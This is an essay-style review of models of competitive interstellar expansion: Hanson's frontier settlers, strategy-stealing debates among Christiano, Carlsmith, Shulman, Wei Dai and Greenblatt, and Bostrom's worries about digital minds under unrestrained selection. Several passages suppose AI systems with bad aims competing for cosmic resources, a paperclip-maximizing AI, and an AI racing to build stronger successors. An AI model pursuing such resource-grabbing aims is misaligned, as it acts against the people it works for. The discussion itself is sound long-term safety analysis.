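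The settlers in Hanson's model are extremely patient investors. They put all their colony's output into growth as long as its capital grows faster than the value of a launch falls with delay. Once further delay would lose more value than growth would add, they turn nearly all the colony's capital into seeds at once.

Colonies will also spend heavily on seeds that are more likely to survive. If engineers double a seed's toughness, halving its risk per light-year, the number of seeds needed for one survivor falls to its square root. In the worked example, it falls from 55 to about 7, so a colony would spend up to seven times as much on each seed. The premium rises with the danger of the flight. In Hanson's own illustration, a trillion plain seeds are worth a million that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are four times as tough.

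Settlers at the leading edge also come to resemble one another. They choose the same sort of oasis, stay for about the same time and launch similar seeds, because anyone with a noticeably slower plan has fallen behind. Hanson suggests they might still emphasize their small differences and treat being nearer the edge as a mark of status.

The front is also undemanding in one respect, because only dust, rock and stars lie ahead, and they don't keep changing tactics as living rivals do. In a later email, Hanson reasoned that large seeds could carry abilities they rarely used, while small ones might lose resource-intensive features such as adaptability and a memory of human desires.

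### Selection at the front of real invasions

Biologists have observed this kind of selection in the laboratory. Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, let bean beetles spread through a series of identical habitats. In some invasions, they prevented the beetles that traveled farthest from collecting at the front and breeding with one another. After ten generations, the other invasions had spread 8.9 percent farther. Their progress was also 41 times as variable, which suggests luck has a large effect on how fast any one front moves.

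Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (2017), in *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, found a similar increase in speed among flour beetles. The beetles at the edge evolved to travel farther but multiply more slowly. Hanson's settlers grow as fast as they can at each oasis, so the parallel is only partial. The evidence from wild animals is weaker. According to *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads*, most field studies have relied on indirect signs, such as how fast a whole population spreads or how body shape varies from place to place.

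Hanson assumes that neighboring oases gain little from working together, and this affects which travelers win at the frontier. *Evolution arrests invasions of cooperative populations* (2015) models organisms that grow best in company, so very small groups die out. When this effect is strong, individuals that travel less take over the front. Similarly, if a colony needed trade or help from several others to grow quickly, the fastest travelers might lose.

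The assumption that colonies are very hard to capture is just as important, because only that keeps Hanson's fast settlers safe from slower neighbors. *Competition at the front of expanding populations* (Eraso and Kardar, 2026) combines a standard equation for the shape of a growing front with one for competition between two types of organism. A type that expands more slowly can still spread sideways along the front and replace the faster type if it wins where the two meet. The front then develops a V-shaped dent, which experimenters have also seen in real populations. In a version where the newcomers need a minimum local share before they gain any advantage, a type that is too slow can't invade.

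### How settlers behave when they fall behind

Even settlers with the best possible plan can have bad luck. A seed lands a little late, or a flight takes longer than usual, and these accidents add up until the lineage has dropped into space where others have already taken many of the oases. To describe this region, Hanson adds two more quantities. Q is the chance that a seed finds an empty oasis, and U is the value that settlers place on having a seed land at a given place and time. Each colony then chooses its plan so that

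U(this landing) = the largest possible value of G · Q · U(next landing).

A landing is worth the number of successful new colonies it leads to, multiplied by what each will be worth. Settlers care about a place mainly for how close it is to the front, and they will wait any length of time for an investment whose returns keep up with the wave.

In the 2008 chapter, settlers who have dropped back therefore find fewer and poorer oases, so they stay longer at each one and send out more seeds, which fly more slowly and less far. They also accept a wider range of oases and devote more resources to defense. On average, each generation is more numerous than the last and farther behind.

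Knowing which oases are still free becomes very valuable. If others have taken 90 percent of the oases, a seed that chooses at random has a 10 percent chance of finding a free one. Under Hanson's formula, that chance rises to 53 percent if the seed picks among oases that look free and a taken oasis looks free only a tenth as often as a free one does. Settlers therefore spend more on observation as space fills up.

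The simple risk function in the worked example fails behind the front. If the risk per light-year were constant, a seed that met crowding would always do better to fly on than to land, so no seed would ever land. Hanson calls this result nonsensical. In this region, the risk per light-year must rise with distance so that landing eventually becomes the better option.

Settlers who have fallen behind the front also take bigger gambles. Suppose that being 10 light-years closer to the front would double the value of a colony's position, and being 10 farther back would halve it. An even chance of either is worth 1.25 times the present position, so the colony should take the bet. Hanson expects such settlers to give up a middling speed for a gamble that could make them much faster or much slower, and to search for unlikely tricks that might return them to the front. Settlers at the front also accept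 a high risk to any one seed, because losses average out over many seeds, but they are warier of dangers that could strike a whole region at once.

Crowding also gives neighbors a reason to cooperate. Hanson imagines "threads", groups of related colonies along one path of settlement. The colonies in a thread avoid sending seeds to the same oasis and keep outsiders away. Threads that do this well would slowly gain a larger share of the front. In 1998 Wei Dai, a computer scientist, suggested to Hanson that if regions concentrated their resources on their borders, they might leave their interiors almost untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long, but said someone would have to build a model to find out.

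### The settlers who stay behind

The front is thin, and most of the space settlers have passed through eventually lies far behind it. If everyone there still cared only about reaching the front, they would leave as soon as they could, and abandoned colonies, crashed seeds and vast quantities of unused matter would remain. Hanson compares this to a wildfire, which burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks standing.

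Settlers in this model "burn" whatever lets a seed grow quickly into a new launch site. Hanson (1999) explained in *Burning Cosmic Commons* that if seeds grew faster on comets than on asteroids, the wave might leave behind systems with many asteroids and few comets. Most of a star's mass and light would survive because settlers could not use it fast enough.

The region could also be full of life. A few colonists might remain at an oasis after the launch, give up on keeping up with the front and develop what is left. Even if this happened at only one oasis in 10,000, the stayers could spread back and fill the region in fourteen doublings. At 140 years per doubling, the time per generation in the worked example, that would take about 2,000 years. It would probably take longer because the best resources would be gone, but still much less time than the wave had been traveling.

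Selection works against leaving such colonists behind, but only weakly. In the worked example, a colony that withholds 1 percent of its resources every time loses about 26 light-years in 100,000 years. A lineage loses far less if it leaves people behind only occasionally, at oases already far from the front. Seeds from those oases have almost no chance of catching up, so withholding some of the oases' resources hardly affects who leads the race.

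Finney went further and argued that selection does nothing to shape what colonies do once they can no longer affect the front. They might die out or do something else entirely. Natural selection similarly does little to keep animals alive after they are too old to reproduce.

Hanson answered with the case of people trapped in a submarine on the seabed. Evolution has not selected them for how they behave without hope of rescue, but they will probably try to escape anyway, because their ancestors did well by trying to escape from situations that only seemed hopeless. Stranded settlers might go on racing for the same reason. Both points are reasonable. Most stranded settlers might keep trying, as Hanson suggests, but nothing would reliably remove the few who stopped, for the reason Finney gives.

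The few who stay behind could matter more than all the rest, because the first people to develop an oasis could hold it indefinitely. The character of a region would then depend for a long time on who happened to stay there. Hanson calls the choice to stay somewhat arbitrary, since it goes against what the race rewards and depends on accidents in how settlers' aims vary. His model therefore predicts the front much more firmly than the far larger region behind it. Local competition might later favor some ways of staying over others, but Hanson does not work this out. On Earth, at least, the qualities that win a race often lose their value afterward. In the simulations of *After the games are over*, slow travelers come to dominate a region long after the front has passed, if fast travelers are at a disadvantage in crowded conditions.

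Slower waves might also fill the space. Hanson guessed in 2000 that most of the settlers who choose to stop would come from later waves out of the same center rather than descend from the leaders. He noted in the 1998 paper that a second wave from the same origin would have covered less than half the volume of the first if it moved at less than about 79 percent of the first wave's speed. In the worked example, settlers who keep half their resources move at about 89 percent of the fastest speed, so their wave would have covered about 71 percent of the fastest wave's volume. They would find the best oases stripped or taken, but would have plenty of slower resources. Hanson says that neglecting such waves is perhaps the most serious gap in the analysis.

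Since this region could be empty, the paper suggests that an alien wave may have passed our solar system long ago. A survey of 230 nearby sun-like stars had found that surrounding material blocked less than 1 percent of each star's light, so nobody there seems to be using much of that light. A wave that had already passed would explain this. The idea could be tested, because astronomers should eventually see a wall of activity where the front is now, a shortage of whatever resources allow the fastest growth, and perhaps the remains of seeds.

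Hanson's later model, presented in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), instead assumes that civilizations expand quickly, last until others displace them and visibly change the space they control. We may see no such regions because aliens who expand fast enough arrive soon after their light does. They would already control most of the places from which they could be seen, and new observers could not evolve there. Hanson and colleagues estimate that humanity could meet such a civilization in about 200 million to 2 billion years. The later model doesn't refute the wildfire, because it assumes the visible changes, but it fits better with a region full of settlers who stayed.

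### How much confidence Hanson has in the model

How well the model describes settlers depends partly on what they inherit. If colonies pass on fixed habits, such as launching after a certain number of years, selection could get the average behavior at the front right but leave settlers poor at adjusting to crowding or to different kinds of oases. If colonies instead pass on the goal of winning, settlers can work out the best response, and the model should describe them better.

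Hanson estimates at least a 5 percent chance that the model will be a good fit for at least 5 percent of our descendants. This estimate allows that the model will probably fail, but it is still a high standard for a forecast a million years ahead. Hanson suggests that even if the model's assumptions turn out to be badly wrong, it can serve as a baseline for comparing other scenarios.

In the chapter, Hanson neither praises this future nor warns against it. He can imagine better and worse futures, and says that whether to welcome this one "must depend on the other realistic options on the table."

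## Whether settlers with other aims can keep up

Hanson explains who reaches the front but leaves open why they want to be there. Some settlers might race because they value expansion for its own sake, and others only because someone else would take the stars if they didn't. Carlsmith argues that people often confuse these two situations, which call for different remedies.

### Wasteful races and conflicts of aims

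In a wasteful race, everyone ends up worse off than they could have been. Two countries that fear each other may both build huge arsenals, although both would rather have small ones and spend the money on something else. They could avoid this with an agreement that each trusts the other to keep. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such agreements, because nobody wants the waste and because better technology may make commitments more credible.

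A conflict of aims is harder to resolve. Carlsmith's main example is the pure expander, an agent that wants growth and resources for their own sake. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn the whole galaxy to get to the next one slightly faster. Even an AI that wanted to turn the universe into paperclips would consider this a waste of material and would readily sign a treaty against it. The pure expander would refuse, because it has no other use for the galaxy. Carlsmith and Shulman both call such agents "locusts", though Carlsmith now regrets the term because it makes them sound like pests.

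Carlsmith cites Hanson's frontier as a standard example of a wasteful race, in which all the settlers would prefer to go slower, while Assadi describes it as selection between aims, in which pure expanders gradually replace everyone else. Both readings have some basis in the model, and which one is right may depend on how long the expansion has gone on. Most settlers might welcome a speed limit early on, but after hundreds of generations, few of those still in front may want one.

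If all the settlers would prefer to slow down, an agreement is enough. But if one of a hundred settlers is a pure expander, an agreement among the other ninety-nine leaves the frontier to the expander. To prevent this, the ninety-nine would have to stop anyone from creating pure expanders, keep existing ones weak, or match their pace. The first two options require a great deal of power over other minds. Matching their pace might not, if settlers with better aims can do whatever the expanders do.

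### Copying a rival's strategy

The claim that settlers with other aims can keep up is called the strategy-stealing assumption. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines that AI with bad aims controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 percent. If the humans split into 99 groups, and each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, by symmetry they should end up with about 99 percent of the influence over the long-term future. Christiano means "flexible" influence, which people can decide how to use later.

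Suppose two rivals are settling the universe, one to fill it with happy lives and the other to fill it with paperclips. Neither aim is a disadvantage while they are securing resources, because both rivals mine the same kinds of asteroids, build the same probes, defend their colonies in the same way and make the same bargains. They would behave differently only once the resources were secure, when one would start building homes and the other would start making paperclips.

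The argument does not require humans to be good at interstellar travel. Carlsmith separates the work, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. When a parent hires a security guard, the guard does the work, the parent's concern directs it, and the children are what that concern is about. Biological humans will almost certainly be uncompetitive workers, but their values could still do well if capable machines acted on them.

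Pure expanders are the clearest exception. Other settlers can copy their methods, but only by consuming resources they hoped to use for other aims. Settlers who refuse to lie or steal can't copy a rival who does both. Christiano thinks strong scruples about how to acquire resources would probably make the assumption fail, unless the majority agreed to crush anyone without them.

Even settlers with no absolute rules may find that the most effective methods are harmful. The fastest-growing colony might be a tyranny or rely on workers who suffer. Free societies have competed well lately, but Carlsmith points out that this evidence covers about a century and a small sample of possible political systems.

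Some settlers would also have vulnerable people to protect. Humans need air, food and a working ecosystem, so a rival could threaten them with an engineered plague. Christiano notes that machines could instead be more vulnerable than humans, since they depend on complicated infrastructure. It could also be easier to convert people to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to a subtle mixture of values. Settlers could protect themselves by cutting off contact with outsiders, but they might consider that a great loss.

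Finally, some agents may not care whether their values change, so they can redesign themselves or send out copies without the checks a more careful agent would need. This exception matters for Shulman's argument below.

Carlsmith admits that the list involves a little cheating, because whoever makes the argument gets to choose the rival. A settler with terrible aims might also have scruples or dependents. The examples make it very likely that, for any given set of good values, some possible rival has an advantage, but they do not show that such a rival will appear. Pure expanders are more worrying than an arbitrarily chosen rival because selection could produce them. If it helps to value power for its own sake, long competition will tend to favor agents who do.

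Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to use as a starting point. The argument also leaves out that a large majority can stop a minority from doing harm instead of copying it.

### Why caution can be a disadvantage

The symmetry argument works best when one side's gain is the other side's loss. Wei Dai's *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* (2026) gives a small game where this isn't the case. At most one of two players, A and B, can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and a loss for both at 0. But A values B's victory at 2, while B values A's victory at 0.

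Player A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button. The button gives A a 60 percent chance of winning, and otherwise both players lose. If A passes, Player B gets the same choice, with the odds in B's favor. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

B would press the button, because pressing is worth 1.8 to B (60 percent of 3) and not pressing is worth 1.5 (an even chance of 3). A knows this, so it expects 1.2 from passing, 1.8 from pressing and 2 from surrendering, and it surrenders. Nobody takes a risk and nothing is wasted, but B wins because A cares more about avoiding disaster, and A cannot copy B's strategy without ceasing to care about that.

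Christiano had described a similar danger, in which 1 percent of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and the other 99 percent can't make an equivalent threat. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Dai that if people could reliably give AI the aims they wanted, competition over long-term resources would, with a few exceptions, be close to a contest for shares of a fixed total. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how much a race for the stars would destroy.

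### Expanding first and spending later

In 2012, Shulman argued that civilizations that want only to expand would have almost no advantage over those with other aims. Two civilizations might begin to spread from nearby stars at about the same time, one wanting to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives and the other wanting only to spread as quickly as possible. Shulman argues that the first should also spread at nearly full speed until it has reached the most distant galaxies it can, and only then start using resources for welfare.

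The delay from carrying a different aim would be tiny. A probe needs maps of the sky, a huge library of technical knowledge and an AI to run it. An instruction to turn to welfare at the end might add one part in a billion to this data. It could be as simple as an order to obey later messages. Most of a probe's mass is in its engines, fuel, shielding and machinery, so Shulman estimates that the instruction might slow travel by one part in a trillion. While the expanders covered 10 billion light-years, a civilization whose probes carried the instruction would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind, which matters far less than the irregular distances between stars.

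In the earlier example, settlers who withheld 1 percent of their resources fell about 26 light-years behind in 100,000 years. With Shulman's penalty, the lag over the same period would be about 130,000 kilometers, a third of the distance to the Moon. The lag is so much smaller because settlers following the plan withhold nothing until the race is over.

If the race went on forever, even a tiny penalty would decide it, because the faster civilization would eventually surround the slower one. But the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away, and probes can never reach those beyond a certain distance. Shulman therefore expects the race to end before such small differences matter.

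Patient settlers would still have to burn some resources. Suppose that burning an oasis increases the number of oases its descendants will hold by 1 percent. This is worthwhile only if the oasis would otherwise have more than 100 descendant colonies. If each colony founds ten others, about 90 percent of all oases belong to the last generation, which has no descendants. Another 9 percent belong to the generation before, whose colonies have only ten descendants each. Patient settlers would burn the remaining 1 percent and keep the rest. Pure expanders would burn the 9 percent as well, but would gain only about 1 percent more oases in the last generation.

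The result is very different if colonies multiply slowly. At the leading edge in Hanson's model, each colony founds only one other on average. Until near the end of a 700-generation race, each colony would have more than 100 successors, so patient settlers would burn about 600 of every 700 oases along their path. Both examples use invented numbers, but they show that Shulman's argument is much stronger if settlers cross the universe in a few large steps.

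One reader agreed with Shulman but thought the plan needed a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Even if the plan works perfectly, it only produces a tie, and an even split of the universe could be half as good as the happier civilization having no rival.

### Whether the original aim would survive

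Shulman expects error-correcting codes to protect the probes' instructions from mutation. The writer Brian Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, doubts that copying is the main difficulty. A complex mind's aims may come from many competing parts, as they do in a brain or an economy, rather than sit in one place where an engineer can copy them.

Self-improvement adds a further problem, because a mind has to decide whether to trust a successor more intelligent than itself. A small chance of error at each upgrade becomes a large one after enough upgrades. Tomasik accepts that a civilization might keep its goals indefinitely once it had fixed them, but leans toward thinking that fixing them is hard.

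Competition could make it even harder for agents to preserve their values. An agent that wants its successors to share its values must test each new design carefully and monitor its distant copies, while an agent that is happy with any powerful successor can skip most of this work. Many countries have lost control of their colonies, some of which became extremely influential. Someone who counts those colonies' influence as the parent country's own might say the parent country did well by letting go.

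Selection also pushes toward faithfulness, because agents who produce faithful successors will have more successors like themselves. It may therefore favor an intermediate degree of faithfulness. If it does, the values of the most powerful agents will keep changing as long as competition continues, and no one will be able to safely stop competing and use what they have won.

This is a serious objection to plans that involve a long series of redesigns. It is weaker against Shulman's plan in the setting Hanson describes, where technology has nearly stopped improving. Settlers there would have little reason to redesign anything, so they could keep copying the same probe. Settlers who left while technology was still improving quickly would face more pressure to redesign hastily. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Tomasik reports a suggestion by the researcher Caspar Oesterheld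 that even an AI with no rivals on Earth might hurry to build stronger successors for fear of competition from aliens.

### How many generations the journey takes

Hanson's settlers stop often because long flights destroy too many seeds. *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, instead describes a civilization that uses a small part of one solar system to send self-copying probes directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe then repeats the process for the stars in its galaxy.

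With the 20-light-year flights of the earlier example, settlers would need more than 700 million generations to get to the limit of the reachable universe, which is about 15 billion light-years away by a measure that allows for cosmic expansion. If each generation had a one-in-a-billion chance of losing its original aim, about half of the lineages would lose it on the way. A journey of only two or three generations would leave almost no opportunity for selection or accidental drift.

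Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considered civilizations that care about speed. Assuming they could convert matter into energy perfectly, Sandberg found that they could use the mass of one solar system to send more than 5,000 tons of probes toward every star in the reachable universe at about 96 percent of light speed. Settlers might also stop occasionally to refuel. At half the speed of light, stopping every billion years would extend a probe's reach by 86 percent, and the probe would still make far fewer stops than Hanson's settlers.

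A group can sometimes reach a distant target sooner by gathering resources before it sets out. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light-years away and arrives in 240 years. Its poorer rival would need 361 years to make the same trip directly. If the rival first gathers resources from nearby stars and then launches faster probes, it can arrive in 214 years. To win, it must spend more than 7 years gathering, but no more than about 40.

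The richer group could have prevented this by also settling the nearby stars. Sandberg finds that when both groups have the same technology and can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources wins, because it can copy its rival's plan and spend what is left on extra speed. This is a fairly pure case of strategy-stealing, and it favors good values only if the people who hold them start with more resources.

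However, long flights may not be the most competitive method. A probe that lands in one part of a galaxy needs tens of thousands of years to spread across the rest. A fleet that collected matter and multiplied on the way might arrive everywhere at once. It is unclear whether this would work, because accelerating all that matter to the fleet's speed would take a great deal of energy. If it did work, it would involve the waste and the many generations that Armstrong and Sandberg's method avoids.

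### What extra speed costs

Reaching the speed of light would take infinite energy, and each equal gain in speed takes more energy than the last. The following figures use Sandberg's assumption of perfect energy conversion and include the fuel a probe needs to brake at its destination. They ignore cosmic expansion.

| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Launch mass per kilogram of payload | Matter converted to launch it | Delay behind light over a billion light-years |
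|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.4 kg | 5.6 kg | 111 million years |
| 0.99 | 14 kg | 86 kg | 10 million years |
| 0.999 | 45 kg | 955 kg | 1 million years |
| 0.9999 | 141 kg | 9,860 kg | 100,000 years |

Each step in the table takes 10 to 15 times as much energy as the one before and removes about nine tenths of the remaining delay. Less efficient rockets would make high speeds much harder to reach. A fusion rocket braking from 87 percent of light speed would need a launch mass about 64,000 times its payload. Dust and radiation also limit speed, and a fast enough collision with a single grain of dust can destroy a small probe.

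Greenblatt and Wei Dai draw different conclusions from resource demands like these. Greenblatt thinks, without much confidence, that settlers could send a vast number of probes at almost top speed with a small fraction of their resources, so burning more would hardly help. Dai replied with a language model's argument that racers would have to convert nearly all local matter into propulsion. Another participant objected that the argument lacked numbers and that getting still closer to top speed would bring no meaningful advantage. Dai agreed that the argument wasn't conclusive.

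Dai then suggested that even if extra speed was useless, settlers could use up resources on more ships or on warships to escort them. This would matter most if no probe could fly much farther than about ten times the distance between neighboring galaxies. Settlers in each new galaxy would then have tempting targets within range and a reason to put a lot of resources into reaching them first.

Dai illustrates the danger with two players who each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each spends an amount c of what it has, and the second galaxy is divided in proportion to spending. Player A therefore ends up with

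U = (0.5 − c_A) + c_A/(c_A + c_B).

If both players want as much as possible at the end, each spends 0.25 galaxies on the race. They divide the second galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 galaxies each. If they had agreed not to race, each would have finished with 1, so racing wastes half a galaxy in total and benefits neither player.

Suppose that B is a pure expander and spends all of its 0.5. A's best response is to spend about 0.21, which wins A 29 percent of the second galaxy, leaves B with 71 percent, and gives A a total of 0.59. But A could offer B 75 percent of the second galaxy in exchange for not racing. A would then finish with 0.75, and B would have more new territory than it could win by racing.

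B should accept the offer if it wants territory, but it has no reason to if it wants to consume resources as fast as possible. Carlsmith's pessimism about agreements is therefore convincing for the second kind of expander but too strong for the first. The bargain also has the drawback of leaving the expander richer when the next galaxy comes within reach.

The toy model may overstate the waste, because in it more spending always wins a larger share. Sandberg finds that spending soon runs into the physical limits on speed, and concludes that powering a fast expansion would use only a very small part of the resources it reached. The main exceptions are settlers who send huge numbers of probes across dangerous space, and rivals at the speed limit who keep launching more probes to improve their odds. Greenblatt's position seems better supported for long flights, and Dai's for short ones.

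Travel may use few resources, but Sandberg warns that settlers too far apart to enforce rules on each other could waste a great deal after they arrive. Most of the value of matter and energy may come from using them in the very distant future, so using them too early could reduce that value by a factor of 10^30. Patient settlers would gain the most from waiting, but they would have to protect their resources the whole time.

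### Whether defense is stronger than attack

Sandberg adds a reason to accept Hanson's assumption that capturing a settled oasis is not worth the effort. A civilization that can turn matter into energy can also destroy its own resources before an invader takes them. The invader would then have made a very long journey for nothing.

Threatening to destroy the resources deters only invaders who want them. Sandberg recognizes this exception, and it might cover pure expanders if they mainly wanted their rivals out of the way. Defenders may also be unwilling to carry out the threat, because settlers who have filled a star system with happy people can't destroy it without killing the people they meant to protect.

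Attackers also have some advantages. A one-kilogram object moving at 90 percent of light speed carries as much energy as about 28 megatons of TNT. If attackers launched a weapon from 100 light-years away at 99 percent of light speed, the defenders would have only about a year between seeing the launch and being hit. The most efficient structures for collecting starlight might be too big to move out of the way. These facts mostly leave Hanson's assumption intact, because it concerns only capture, but they make it less clear that settlers could live at an oasis in peace.

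Carlsmith is struck by how confident some people are that defense wins in space. If they are wrong, settlers with other aims would face an arms race against pure expanders, who would have no better use for their resources than building weapons. Someone who gives defense an 80 percent chance of winning, and expects to lose everything otherwise, should expect to lose about 20 percent of the future's value, which is still a very large loss.

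Greenblatt's main exception to the idea of a fixed total is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be stable, and some future technology might trigger a change that destroyed everything it reached. Defenses around one star would not stop this. A small group that didn't mind the destruction could threaten everyone, so preventing it might require policing wherever people settled.

Pure expanders could also be aliens. Carlsmith thinks a civilization that suppressed competition at home would lose if it met powerful alien expanders, or at least be drawn into a wasteful arms race. But Carlsmith also suspects that life is so rare that no aliens are within reach.

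### Dying out and losing share

Bostrom's two senses of being outcompeted, extinction and a shrinking share, can look very different to the losers. Suppose two groups start with equal holdings, and one group's holdings grow 1 percent faster per century. After about 139,000 years, the slower group will own only a millionth of the total. If its holdings have also been growing, its members may be richer than ever and not notice that their share has shrunk.

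If strong defense keeps settled stars safe, slower settlers can keep what they reach, and their share shrinks only until there is nothing left to claim. Without that defense, a group with a millionth of the resources survives only while its larger neighbors leave it alone.

Even a very small share of the stars could be enormous. Sandberg estimates that the reachable universe has about 10^22 stars and our galaxy about 10^10. Settlers who kept 0.1 percent of the total would have as many stars as a billion galaxies like ours. People who mainly want their own civilization to last and do well might be content with that, but those who want the universe to contain as many good lives as possible would regard it as the loss of nearly everything, unless the expanders' lives were also good.

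## What life would be like under unrestrained selection

In this scenario, nothing ever limits competition among digital minds, and the minds that gain resources fastest end up with nearly everything. Whether this would be bad depends on whether the winners are conscious, whether their lives are good, and how much the result is worth compared with what the same resources could have produced. Because a mind's income does not determine how it feels, people who agree about wages and settlement can still disagree about these questions.

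Bostrom's 2004 paper describes two ways things could go wrong while technology and intelligence kept advancing. Either nobody would remain to enjoy the results, or conscious workers would remain but do nothing except work. Bostrom offers these as possibilities, not predictions, that give reason to doubt the "Panglossian view", the belief that evolution will keep producing better forms of life because it has done so before.

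### Minds that outsource themselves

The outsourcing scenario begins when engineers learn to separate an emulation's abilities into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more, and the standard spreads. An emulation finds it cheaper to rent an arithmetic module than to do its own accounts. Later it rents a language module to put its thoughts into words, and then an executive module that examines its goals and manages its affairs. Some emulations prefer to do these things themselves. Bostrom compares them to people who knit their own cardigans, and expects them to lose out over time to minds that buy whatever others can do more efficiently.

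Each purchase makes sense, and nobody has to decide to give up consciousness. But after enough purchases, the economy may consist of modules much simpler than a mind and networks much larger than a mind. Few people think that accounting software has welfare, and most value a corporation only for what it does for human beings. If the same is true of the new modules and networks, a society could have far more wealth and intelligence than ours but nobody to benefit from them. Bostrom objects to a world that contains only unconscious machines. He does not object to machines replacing biological humans in itself, because he thinks a conscious machine's welfare would matter too.

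Breaking minds up this far may never be efficient. Firms do some work themselves because finding, checking and paying outside suppliers adds costs, and a mind might keep its abilities together for the same reason. Bostrom accepts that a math module might have to fit a particular language module, and both a particular executive module. The most efficient unit could then be about as complex as a human mind. He sees no good reason to be confident of this, because human brains, unlike software, developed without any way to copy their parts at will or send large amounts of data directly to one another.

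The modules might also form conscious wholes. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether consciousness is fragile or comes with any agent that can reflect on itself and model the world. If it comes with self-reflection, outsourcing might reduce the number of conscious minds without eliminating them, since something in the network would still have to keep track of its own goals. If consciousness depends on details of the human brain, competition could remove it even without outsourcing. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) points out that emulations might lose their human form through a long series of improvements, or that AI built from scratch might replace them. Pleasure and pain could disappear too, if an explicit representation of an agent's goals motivated it better than good and bad feelings did.

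### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers are conscious but have no time for anything they would enjoy for its own sake. People like jokes, games, art, dancing, friendship and parenting because the dispositions behind them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Such activities may not help digital workers compete. The most competitive life might be endless, repetitive work aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

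The philosopher Josef Pieper wrote of "total work", a process that turns people into workers and little else. Aeon's *If work dominated your every moment would life be worth living?* says a world of total work is unmistakably close to our own. But people who work too much today can still want a rest, and their children may choose to live differently, whereas selection over a long period would make minds that wanted rest rarer.

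There is an evolutionary reason to hope for something better. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a fit bird can carry, so it is reliable evidence of fitness, and peahens evolved to find it attractive. Poems, parties and expensive clothes may similarly be evidence of intelligence, wealth or good connections. If digital minds also needed to impress one another, play and art might survive because they were useful for this.

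Bostrom doubts that elaborate display would survive among digital minds. Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, and a mind that reproduces by copying itself needs no courtship. Digital minds may also have ways to prove their qualities that use fewer resources. Professional lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly might certify whatever trait a client cared about. One audit could cover a million identical copies, so they would not each have to prove themselves separately, as animals do.

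Some displays also have no value in themselves. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, competing chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of their own wealth. Bostrom says that even if digital minds did use costly signals, the signals might be more like a toad's croak than a nightingale's song.

Audits work best for traits that an inspector can define in advance. Certifying that a mind will have good ideas about a problem nobody has met yet would be harder, and conversation or play might remain a good way to find out. Some of what Bostrom fears losing could therefore survive, but only to the extent that it helped with the work.

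### Whether poor lives can be good

Hanson is less worried about hard lives. In his 2008 chapter, he finds nobility and happiness on the frontier and adds only that a life of tough competition seems normal to the settlers. He gives more of a reason in a passage from *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes on Econlib. Wages near subsistence have in effect been the rule for almost all animals, almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, and a billion humans even now. If most of those lives were worth living, low wages alone cannot make an emulation's life worthless. In a discussion of the book, Hanson guessed that a typical emulation would live about 10 percent above subsistence.

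Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) discusses surveys in which people living in poverty take a less romantic view of it than some outsiders do. The surveys are good evidence against the claim that poverty is harmless, but not against Hanson's more modest claim that a poor life can be worth living. Poor emulations would also escape much of what makes human poverty so bad, because they need not suffer from hunger or disease. Bostrom imagines them working in mountaintop palaces or beside blue lagoons, since virtual scenery is cheap. Their poverty would mainly mean having no free time and no savings, because they would have to pay for hardware and energy even when idle.

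Hanson defended competition more broadly on the blog Overcoming Bias, in reply to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*. Alexander fears that competition will force our descendants to give up everything they value. Competition has governed life on Earth for four billion years, including at least half a billion years of animals with brains. Hanson thinks the lives of these animals, and of the hundred billion humans so far, have been worth living on average. He expects our descendants' values to keep changing and finds modest changes acceptable. For example, if people came to communicate mostly in text, they might lose interest in music and enjoy other arts instead.

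This record is weaker evidence than it seems. Bostrom asks the reader to suppose that life dies out on 99.9 percent of planets before intelligent observers evolve. Observers on the remaining planets would all look back on a long history of success, just as we do, so our own history cannot show that success was likely. Some of Hanson's evidence still stands, because miserable people can study history too, so Bostrom's argument does not explain why so many people are fairly happy. But Hanson's average also includes a vast number of wild animals, and people disagree about whether most of these animals have good lives. Hanson also expects that competition will eventually lead our descendants to value reproduction directly and abstractly, which would be a much larger change than the one in the music example.

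### Love of work and fear of failure

A digital mind's mood may depend little on its circumstances, because somebody could adjust it directly with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery. Bostrom therefore warns against imagining how we would feel in an emulation's place. Surveys of human happiness don't help much either. People around the world rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, but a mood that suited hunter-gatherers may not suit edited minds in virtual offices. If investors own the workers, they will choose the workers' mood, and competition will push them toward whichever mood is most productive.

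That mood could be joyful eagerness, in which case Bostrom thinks an economy of emulations might be close to paradise. But cheerful workers may waste energy or have fanciful ideas that their employers do not want. The best attitude for most jobs might instead be an anxious determination to avoid mistakes. Bostrom compares such a life to running up a steep treadmill with 49 years to go until the next break, which will also be your death. He claims only that we cannot rule this out.

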